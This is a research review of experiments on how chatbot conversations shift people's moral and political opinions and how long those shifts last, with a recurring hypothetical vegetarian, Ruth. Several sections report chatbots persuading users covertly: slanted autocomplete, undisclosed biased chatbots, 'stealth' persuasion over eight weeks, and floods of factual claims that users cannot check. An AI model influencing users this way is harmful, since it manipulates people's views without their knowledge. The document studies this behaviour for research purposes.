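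The study provides fairly good evidence that a five-minute conversation can change how people rate a minor wrong, but weak evidence that the change lasts two weeks. Randomizing the direction in which the chatbot tried to move people's ratings for every scenario would have avoided most of the difficulty and also shown whether conversation can make people harsher about something they already condemn.

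### Unfamiliar cases and established convictions

People in these experiments mostly judged situations they had never thought about. Teng and colleagues chose scenarios that people rated as moderately immoral, so that opinions could shift in either direction, and Landes and colleagues kept dilemmas on which advice had already swayed people. These choices are sensible for detecting an effect, but they favour cases on which people's opinions are easy to change.

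Advice may have less effect when people already lean strongly one way. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) first asked 111 Japanese adults to judge the trolley cases without advice. In the switch case, 50.5% approved of the sacrifice, but only 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger off the bridge. In a second study, with 1,814 other people divided among these cases and two non-moral tasks, advice changed judgments of the switch case but had no significant effect on the bridge case.

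This conflicts with the American results, in which advice had a very large effect on judgments about the bridge case. The studies differed in their participants and in the wording of the advice. Krügel and colleagues also analysed only people who correctly remembered the advice and its source, which may have enlarged the effect they found. It is still unclear how much a chatbot's advice can change even a common intuition about the bridge case.

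In a dissertation for the University of Regensburg, Wolff had people make a moral decision before they received advice, which came a little closer to testing established views. They often changed their decision when the advice opposed it, whether the advisor was human or artificial. But they had held these positions only since the start of the experiment.

Ruth has lived by her conviction for six years, so if a chatbot persuades her that eating meat is acceptable, she has to reconsider all those meals and what she thought of her brother at lunch. She has nothing to give up if it persuades her to think less badly of the manager who promoted a relative. She has also heard most of the arguments for eating meat and found answers to them, whereas the students in Hong Kong had a few seconds to form an opinion of the manager before the chatbot began to question it.

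Krügel and colleagues believe that people with firm moral convictions will rely less readily on a chatbot's advice. Neither they nor Landes, Lyu, Teng and their colleagues measured conviction, so these experiments do not test this belief.

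## Follow-up studies of chatbot persuasion on contested issues

Many people join an experiment with settled views on issues like immigration or taxes, which they can't have about a manager in an invented story. Some hold these views as moral convictions. Researchers have had chatbots argue about public issues with tens of thousands of people, and several teams questioned the same people again weeks or months later. They measured opinions on policy, support for candidates, feelings about a minority and belief in conspiracy theories. The results are a good guide to how long a chatbot's influence lasts on contested subjects, but a less direct guide to moral convictions, because the studies didn't separate people who saw an issue in moral terms from people who didn't.

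### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a stance on one of ten UK policy issues from 0 to 100, then discussed it with a partner who tried to persuade them. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was an AI model or a human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

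The human persuaders included experts. Ordinary online workers shifted opinions by 4.7 percentage points more than the control conversation did. The shift was 6.9 points for professional canvassers, 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 8.3 for a group of 56 elite debaters that included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, the researchers paid them to prepare, and the best persuader in the group won £1,000.

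The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, they shifted opinions by 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking with an AI model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with the different groups of humans.

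### The number of factual claims

Much of the AI models' advantage came from writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues made the models reply as slowly and briefly as a debater would, and the models then did no better than the coached debaters.

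Slowing the models down cut the number of factual claims they made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

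*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier set of experiments that supported the same conclusion. In them, 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and a model told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points.

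If that rate held for any number of claims, leaving out about 25 claims would have made the slowed-down models in the later study 7.5 pp less persuasive. They were only 4.2 pp less persuasive, which suggests that additional claims matter less when there are already many. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

It is unclear why the number of claims matters. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possibilities: every claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining it. The first two are compatible with revision, but the third isn't, because people don't weigh the reasons. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, participants received a new one about every 23 seconds, so they can't have weighed many of them carefully.

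This method should work less well on someone like Ruth, whose objection to killing animals doesn't depend on facts about protein or rural jobs. In Luttrell's marijuana experiment, practical arguments had the least effect on people with moral reasons for their view, which fits this expectation. But neither large study reports whether factual claims were less persuasive to people with moral convictions.

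### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back. Of those who had discussed policy issues, 2,782 (about two thirds) rated the same stances again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10).

The effect of the AI models had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 1.9), so the researchers could no longer detect it. Thus 14% of the original effect persisted for the AI models and 5% for the humans. These percentages are imprecise. For the AI models, the interval corresponds to about 3% to 26% of the original effect.

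Even so, a detectable effect ten months after a single conversation with a stranger is remarkable. A participant who raises a rating just to please the researchers has little reason to keep it raised until the following autumn. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and a third of participants were missing from it. However, people who had talked with an AI model were as likely to return as people who had talked with a human, and the AI models still had a larger effect than the humans after the researchers corrected for missing participants.

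If the panel surveys are a guide, the average shift of 1.9 percentage points may come from lasting change in a few people, such as a 19-point shift in one in ten, rather than a tiny shift in everyone. The average alone isn't enough to confirm this.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants either had an unrelated chat or discussed the charity Save the Children with an AI model or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for it. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI model by about 21 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. By then, neither effect was detectable, and the difference between the AI model and the canvassers had shrunk from 14.7 to 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to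 5.0).

Giving to a children's charity is closer to a moral choice than most of the policy questions are, and it cost participants a small amount of real money. The simplest reading is that the AI model persuaded people to donate that day without making them more generous. A lasting change in a value such as benevolence should have affected the second decision too.

### Other follow-ups

Several other teams recontacted people between one and 18 weeks after they had talked with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues did so after a month in one of their 2025 experiments. Hause Lin's team had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe the results, including those of a survey a month later, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

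Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied factual beliefs. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then answered that evidence in a conversation of about eight minutes, while a control group chatted with the model about something else.

Two studies came closer to moral questions. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, argue that people should be free to buy and sell kidneys. The comparison group wrote a paragraph about their own view instead of talking with a chatbot, so it was not an active control. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o imitate deep canvassing in conversations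 about transgender rights. Their comparison group did nothing between the two sets of questions.

In the table, effects are in points on a 0 to 100 scale, with 95% intervals in brackets where they are available.

| Study | What it measured | Effect at once | Follow-up | Effect at follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI models | Policy opinions | 12.9 | 5–10 months | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
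| Same study, human persuaders | Policy opinions | 7.3 | 5–10 months | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Policy opinions | About 9 | 1 month | About 3 to 4 | 36–42% |
| Lin's team, in Vargiu and Nai | Support for a candidate | 2 to 3 | 1 month | About 1 | About a third |
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 2 months | No detectable decline | Nearly all |
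| Sheen | Attitude to kidney markets | About 7 | 18 weeks | About 4.5 (−2 to 11) | Unclear |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Warmth towards transgender people | 3.9 (2.4 to 5.5) | 1 week | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.7) | Unclear |

The kidney figures convert a nine-point scale to 100 points, and the interval is a rough calculation from the thesis's test statistic.

In the political studies, which agree fairly well, people lost around 60% of the shift in their views within a month and most of the rest over the following months. Lyu and colleagues found that more than half of their chatbots' effect on moral inclinations remained, but they followed up after only two weeks.

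People who already had a side often shifted slightly after talking with a chatbot. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump after talking with a chatbot that supported him, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking with one that supported her. Few people changed how they planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved people about 10 points towards a candidate they had not favoured. The American shifts were smaller, perhaps because voters had already heard most of what could be said about Trump by the summer of 2024.

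### Why conspiracy beliefs stayed changed

In the conspiracy experiment, belief was no higher two months after the conversation than immediately after it. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

*Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern about it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the team had found that its screening criteria differed between the manuscript and the published analysis. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later. The more detailed figures here come from the original paper, and the corrected ones may differ somewhat.

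Conspiracy beliefs may have stayed changed, while opinions on policy drifted back, because participants had written down the evidence for their conspiracy beliefs and the chatbot responded to it. Someone who believes that only explosives could have made a building collapse, and then learns how fire weakens steel, has lost a reason for the belief and won't easily get it back. A person's view of a housing policy rests on many considerations, and the news adds more each week. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in their participants, models and questions, so we can't be sure that the subject caused the difference.

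If it is right, a chatbot might change a moral conviction most lastingly when the conviction depends on a factual belief that the chatbot can refute. Suppose Ruth objects to eating mussels only because she believes they feel pain. If a chatbot convinces her that they don't, she may never object to eating them again. Her objection to veal, by contrast, doesn't depend on any single factual belief of that kind.

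Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The chatbots could raise belief in the theory substantially, as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the increase. How long a shift lasts therefore depends partly on what people hear afterwards, which the other follow-up studies did not control.

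### The kidney study's 18 weeks

Sheen's thesis is the second-longest of these follow-ups, after the ten-month one. Kidney markets are a good subject because many people find selling organs morally repugnant, while most economists support it. The thesis's abstract reports that the change persisted at 18 weeks, which is true only in a limited sense.

Among the people who talked with the chatbot and returned after 18 weeks, the average attitude rose from 3.95 to 4.27 on the nine-point scale, a statistically significant change. In the comparison group, it went from 3.61 to 3.57. But a significant change in one group and not the other does not establish that the groups differ. When Sheen compared them directly, the difference was significant immediately and after a week, but not after seven weeks (p = 0.20) or 18 weeks (p = 0.15), when only 350 of the original 632 participants remained. The effect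 could have mostly lasted or disappeared, and the results are compatible with both.

The chatbot gave each of four groups a different kind of argument, based on overall benefit, moral duty, emotion or a story. None was clearly more persuasive than the others at first. After seven weeks, only the group that heard a story still differed significantly from its starting point (p = 0.045), but the four groups did not differ significantly from one another, so this is weak evidence that stories have a more lasting effect.

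A second experiment in the thesis is more informative about how people hold on to a new view. A week after talking with a chatbot about kidney markets or free trade, participants wrote down an argument they had heard. Those who recalled the conversation more vividly had shifted slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but how accurately they recalled the argument was essentially unrelated to how much they had shifted (−0.01). If people kept their new attitude because they still accepted the reasons for it, we might expect those who remembered the reasons to keep more of it. But people can sensibly keep a conclusion after forgetting the argument for it, so this doesn't prove that the change was drift.

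### Moral matching and canvassing by chatbot

Moral matching has so far done little to make chatbots more persuasive, although it seemed likely to suit them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, models told to use moral reframing or deep canvassing were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Giving the models personal information about the participant increased persuasion by only about 0.4 percentage points.

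Two smaller projects had similar results. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had chatbots talk with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Arguments tailored to participants' values reduced this belief about as much as arguments tailored to their information. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports shifts of 2.5 to 4 percentage points on political issues, with no clear advantage for messages customized to the individual.

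Crabtree and colleagues made the fullest attempt. Before talking with GPT-4o, 2,877 Americans answered a questionnaire on how much they cared about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers gave GPT-4o each person's scores and told it to base its case for transgender rights on the concerns that mattered most to that person. They also told it to be respectful, avoid arguing, and draw out the participant's own values, as a canvasser would.

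The transcripts show that the matching only partly worked. In about nine conversations out of ten, the chatbot relied on fairness more than on any other concern, whatever the participant cared about. It used both of a person's top two concerns in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%. People with a better match felt warmer towards transgender people immediately afterwards, but a week later the quality of the match no longer made a difference. The researchers had not randomized the quality of the match, and a chatbot that favours fairness will match best with people who already care about fairness. They controlled for such differences, but rightly call the evidence suggestive.

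Participants who cared more about purity, loyalty and authority changed their views on transgender rights less. Moral matching should be most useful for these people, since the usual arguments from fairness don't appeal to them.

According to the abstract, the gains diminished within a week. The effect on people's intentions to act, such as signing a petition, clearly did, falling from 0.23 to 0.04 standard deviations. But the estimated effect on their views on rights, such as whether Congress should outlaw job discrimination against transgender people, barely changed, from 0.088 standard deviations right after the conversation to 0.087 a week later. The later estimate was less precise, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.20, after more than half of the participants had dropped out. The study therefore can't establish whether the effect on these views lasted.

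Human canvassers changed attitudes on the same subject for at least three months, but they stood at people's doors and told stories from their own lives, which GPT-4o could only simulate. Canvassing may depend on a person having taken the trouble to come and listen. But the human persuaders in the 2026 experiments who relied on stories, values or listening were no more effective than those who relied on facts, so the typed format may be part of the reason.

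### Confidence went down but not up

A chatbot can change how sure people are without changing which side they are on. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken a participant's stated view on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. A control group had a non-political conversation. Attempts to weaken a view made people less confident in it for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen a view did not make them more confident.

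This is evidence that one conversation does not easily entrench people's existing views. That may be partly because people who already feel sure have little room to become surer. Supporters may also have heard most of the arguments for their own side, so a chatbot has more to tell them about the other. Lin's experiments showed a similar asymmetry, since chatbots had little effect on people who already supported the candidate.

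The experiment measured people's confidence in their beliefs about political issues, so we can't tell from it whether their moral conviction also weakened. One can rise while the other falls, as happened among people who read about the cost of hiring algorithms.

### The missing measure of moral conviction

None of the main reports by Hackenburg, Costello, Sheen or Crabtree and their colleagues includes a test of whether people with stronger moral convictions shifted less or returned to their old view sooner. This is the largest gap in the evidence on chatbots and contested issues. Researchers can measure moral conviction with two or three questions, and the samples were large enough for such a test.

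The closest substitute for a measure of moral conviction is a rating of importance. Costello and colleagues asked participants how important their conspiracy theory was to their understanding of the world. Among those who gave the highest rating, the conversation still reduced belief by 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4), less than half the average effect in either experiment.

In the election experiments, the Republicans most convinced of fraud changed the most, perhaps because they had the most room to change. Extreme beliefs evidently respond differently from beliefs that are central to someone's outlook, which is one more reason not to infer the effect of moral conviction from either. Also, a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so someone may care about it intensely and still think evidence could settle it.

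### Adding up a year of conversations

All these studies measured the effect of one conversation, or at most a few, about an issue. Someone who talks with a chatbot every day might hear the same side of an issue many times. How much that repetition would add depends on whether what remains of each shift fades or accumulates.

Suppose that a chatbot argues with a person about the same policy once a month for a year, and that each conversation has the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found, 12.9 pp at once and 1.9 pp after ten months. One possibility is that every shift fades by the same percentage each month, and that the remains of earlier shifts simply add to the new one. The share that survives each month would be:

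(1.9 / 12.9)^(1/10) ≈ 0.826

A shift would then lose about 17% of its size every month. Right after the twelfth conversation, the total would be:

12.9 × (1 − 0.826^12) / (1 − 0.826) ≈ 67 points

If the conversations went on for years, the total would level off at 12.9 / (1 − 0.826), or about 74 points.

This is implausible. A person who starts at 40 on a 100-point scale can move at most 60 points, and someone who already mostly agrees has even less room to move. Steady fading would also leave 83% of a shift after one month, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% remained. If 39% remains after one month and then fades steadily to the ten-month figure, the total after twelve conversations would be about 47 points, which is still hard to believe.

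Another possibility is that nearly all of each shift fades but a small part is permanent. If the 1.9 pp is permanent and each conversation adds the same amount, a year of monthly conversations would produce a lasting shift of about 23 points (12 × 1.9). Because the interval around 1.9 is wide, the total could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 points. A 23-point shift in a year would be very fast, since change within generations took 16 years to raise American acceptance of same-sex relationships by 21 percentage points, although that figure is a share of people and not an average rating.

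The third possibility is that repeating the same arguments adds no lasting change. The second conversation would remind the person of the first and push the rating back up by about 13 points, but it would then sink again to about 2 points above where it started. After twelve conversations, the lasting change would still be about 2 points. This has some support, since additional claims seem to matter less when there are already many, and the moral repetition effect flattens out after the first few exposures. A chatbot with new arguments each month might do better until it ran out of good ones.

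These studies don't show which of the three is right. Participants in the 2026 experiments could take part in several sessions, but each session within an experiment covered a different issue, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future work. The calculations also leave out everyone else the person talks to. If a single correction can undo what a chatbot has persuaded someone to believe about a conspiracy, then a brother, a newspaper or a second chatbot could undo part of each month's shift before the next conversation.

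They also assume that a chatbot spends 15 minutes each month trying to change the person's mind, using as many facts as it can produce. Ruth would probably notice that and could close the window. Most of her conversations with a chatbot are about recipes and emails, and in those it has no instruction to persuade her of anything.

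## Experiments with chatbots that are not trying to persuade

When someone asks a chatbot for a menu or help with an email, the answer may be slanted even though the chatbot isn't trying to persuade them. Several research teams have studied this situation. In their experiments, people look up a fact, write a short essay or discuss a subject with an AI that the researchers have either given a leaning or left with its default one. This is closer to everyday use than a conversation in which a chatbot tries to persuade people, since users have less reason to be on their guard.

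Chatbots often use techniques that could persuade people even when answering ordinary questions. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations in which users asked five models for information or advice, then checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. All but three of 7,657 replies contained at least one, compared with 63% of human replies to similar questions on Reddit. But the most common technique was an appeal to logic, so almost any answer that gives a reason would count. Framing, which stresses some aspects of a subject over others, appeared in 34% of the models' replies. The study did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's views.

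### Slanted summaries

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot how dairy farming works. It could start an accurate summary with milk yields or with the separation of calves from their mothers, and in neither case would it be arguing for anything.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether bias in AI-written history affects readers' opinions. The 1,912 American participants read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and 1968 student protests that called for courses on the histories of ethnic minorities. Some read text from Wikipedia, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, written either in its default manner or with a deliberate liberal or conservative framing. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use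 the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries made opinions more liberal by 0.10 points, equivalent to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Deliberate liberal framing had about twice the effect and moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts. Conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives.

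The evidence that the default summaries had an effect is weaker. The effect was significant in the whole sample but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect within each group. GPT-4o's summaries left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but we can't tell from this comparison which text was neutral.

The researchers chose these events because few people know much about them. Daniel Karell thinks they would probably have found no effect with a well-known event such as the September 11 attacks (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). He also suggests that the effects could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts (Yale University, 2026, *AI’s hidden bias*). The experiment measured opinions once, right after reading, so it did not test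 this.

Search engines also show AI summaries to people who did not ask for them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on four publicly debated topics. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to its stance than did those who saw none. The summaries stressed health benefits or health harms, so these views were probably more about risk than about right and wrong.

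AI summaries can also reduce slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports an audit of 41,331 summaries that three web browsers made of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets. The summaries were less politically biased than the articles. Someone who switches from a partisan newspaper to a chatbot might therefore be exposed to less slant.

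### Suggestions while people write

A writing assistant can influence people more directly, by supplying words that they adopt as their own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about social media with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Participants' writing moved towards that side, as did the attitudes they later reported in a survey. Most did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in the same article that writing with an AI "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

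The researchers called the shift "likely transient" and no greater than the shifts caused by ordinary advertising. They wrote this when explaining why the experiment had done participants little harm, but they did not yet know how long the effect lasted.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) later included more clearly moral subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people, described in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardized testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of its bias. The suggestions changed opinions more than pre-written arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

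The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning helped. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says this surprised the team because both methods can protect people against misinformation. One explanation is that participants had written the biased view themselves, and people tend to adopt positions they have put into words. The warnings also didn't identify which sentences participants would have written without the assistant.

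Suppose Ruth, who thinks eating meat is wrong, is declining an invitation to a barbecue and accepts the suggestion "I'm not a big fan of meat". She has described a moral conviction as a preference, and if she did this often, she might come to think of it as one. However, the experiments measured which side people took, not how moral the issue seemed to them.

### Chatbots with an undisclosed side

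In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without telling them about any bias. In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about two relatively obscure political topics, one of which was covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end by divorce. In another task, they decided how to divide a public budget.

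Opinions and budgets moved towards the chatbot's side, even among people from the other party. Petrova (2025), in *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, reports that a few exchanges were enough and that people who knew more about AI may have been less affected. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, summarize the work as showing that recognizing the bias gave little protection. Warnings about writing assistants also failed.

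Wise and colleagues wanted to test whether framing an issue in terms of a value is enough to change a decision. They had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with a chatbot that favoured lower spending, higher spending or neither. Both slanted chatbots appealed to fiscal conservatism without naming it. But they also told both chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of framing.

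Support for defence spending, measured on a scale from 1 to 8, fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that favoured cuts and by 0.25 points with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Support rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that favoured higher spending, which differed significantly from the neutral chatbot's effect.

Wise and colleagues also report that chatbots backfired when they clashed with a person's politics, but the evidence is thin. After talking with the chatbot that favoured cuts, 12 of 35 conservatives moved towards higher spending, but so did 9 of 35 after talking with the neutral one. They describe over half of liberals as resisting the case for higher spending, but in their table 52% did not change their answer, 37% moved towards higher spending and only 11% moved away from it.

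### Chatbots with no instructed side

The most direct way to test whether a chatbot leans one way by default is to assign it no side. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) did this in *DeliberationBench* with six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. In the study, 4,088 Americans talked with the models, either about proposals on voting, energy, taxes, benefits or chatbot design, or about travel as an active control. Among those who discussed the proposals, 44% said the conversation had changed their views.

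On the political questions, the average person's answer changed by 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That figure counts changes in either direction, including the noise that appears when people answer the same question twice, so we can't compare it with the average shifts in persuasion experiments. The researchers call the shifts modest compared with those produced by models told to persuade. The six models did not differ significantly overall, although participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

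Hewitt and colleagues also tried to judge whether the chatbots' influence was good, using deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, citizens read balanced material, talk with people who disagree and question experts, which is close to revision on a large scale. On average, the chatbots moved opinions in directions similar to those in earlier polls on the same proposals, while conversations about travel did not. This is mildly encouraging, but people can reach the same conclusion by reasoning or by drifting, and the researchers acknowledge that the process may differ. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank in the polls but not after the chatbot conversations.

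In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 British adults for their views on feminism, which many people see in moral terms, on a scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the researchers had assigned GPT-4o that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when they had assigned it the opposite one. People still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" when GPT-4o had no assigned position.

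On a 100-point scale, that last shift is 3.7 points, more than a third of the effect of assigning GPT-4o the same side. It is the best evidence in these experiments that a default leaning can influence views on a familiar and contested moral subject. But Frantzi and colleagues measured it right after the conversation and could not rule out that some participants gave the answer that seemed more socially acceptable.

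Other results are mixed. In *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change, Black Lives Matter* (Barncard, 2024), people sceptical of human-caused climate change or of the Black Lives Matter movement became more supportive after talking with a chatbot, even though they disliked the conversation. Regression to the mean could explain part of the change, since these people began towards one end of the scale. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved towards theirs.

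### What people knew and noticed

The experiments differ in how settled people's views were likely to be and in whether people could tell that something was influencing them.

| Study | Subject | Familiar? | Moral? | Did people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Strikes, social justice in schools | The events were not | Partly | Not reported |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Social media | Yes | Only slightly | Mostly not |
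| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Death penalty, felon voting, testing | Mostly | The first two, for many | Mostly not |
| Fisher and colleagues | Covenant marriage and others, budgets | The political topics were not | Partly | Some did, with little benefit |
| Wise and colleagues | Defence spending | Yes | Partly | Not reported |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Voting, energy, taxes, chatbots | Some of it | Mostly not | 44% said their views had changed |
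| Frantzi and colleagues | Feminism | Yes | For many | They found each version about equally persuasive |

The researchers recorded opinions, not moral conviction, so the answers in the "Moral?" column are judgments about the topics. The results on the death penalty and feminism show that familiarity with a topic doesn't prevent people's opinions from shifting. But someone can know a topic well and have only a mild opinion about it, and the average shifts may come mainly from such people.

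### Which way models lean on moral questions

If chatbots' default leanings do influence users, the direction of those leanings will determine which way users drift. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues compared several models with a representative sample of Americans on realistic moral dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They were also more likely to favour doing nothing when following a rule conflicted with achieving the best outcome.

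Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might answer "no" both to someone who asks "Should I report my colleague?" and to someone who asks "Should I keep quiet?" This tendency would therefore push users in different directions depending on how they ask, while the preference for inaction is more likely to push them all towards leaving things as they are.

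Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models differ more from one another on the use of animals. Their slants on political issues seem to be more alike. *IssueBench* (2025) measured these slants with about 2.5 million realistic requests for writing help on 212 issues, and Hewitt and colleagues cite it as evidence that political biases are highly correlated across models. Switching to another chatbot might therefore change what Ruth reads about veal more than what she reads about immigration.

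A model's leaning can also affect how well it argues. When Frantzi and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue that feminism had not gone far enough, it addressed the reasons given by 83% of the users who disagreed. When told to argue the opposite, it did so for only 25% and changed the subject more often. GPT-4o may lean towards feminism, or there may be fewer good arguments for the other side.

Developers have since retired or replaced many of the models in these studies, and a newer model may lean another way.

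### Eight weeks of passing remarks

Nearly all these experiments took place in a single session. The main exception is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Its chatbot was told to persuade people, but only secretly and in passing, so the study is a useful test of how much a slant can influence people in ordinary use.

The researchers built a chatbot service, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified version, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

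Eight weeks of passing remarks shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 point on a 100-point scale. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 12 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found a shift close to this size on policy issues.

Part of the reason is that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw a mention. Assignment to this version raised the share of people who saw at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, it was about 0.07 standard deviations for each of them (0.034 / 0.51), still far below the effect of the open conversation. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

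Weekly surveys found no clear growth in the effect over time, and people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for arguments were no more persuaded, although they heard more than twice as many. The effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a suitable conversation within a day of the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one within a week. This suggests that the effect faded quickly, although the groups were not randomly assigned. The results favour the possibility that repetition adds little lasting change, at least when people hear only two or three remarks in two months.

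A slant may have a longer-lasting effect when it runs through a whole conversation. In an earlier part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with either a balanced chatbot or one that presented it favourably. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 60% of the shift remained three weeks later.

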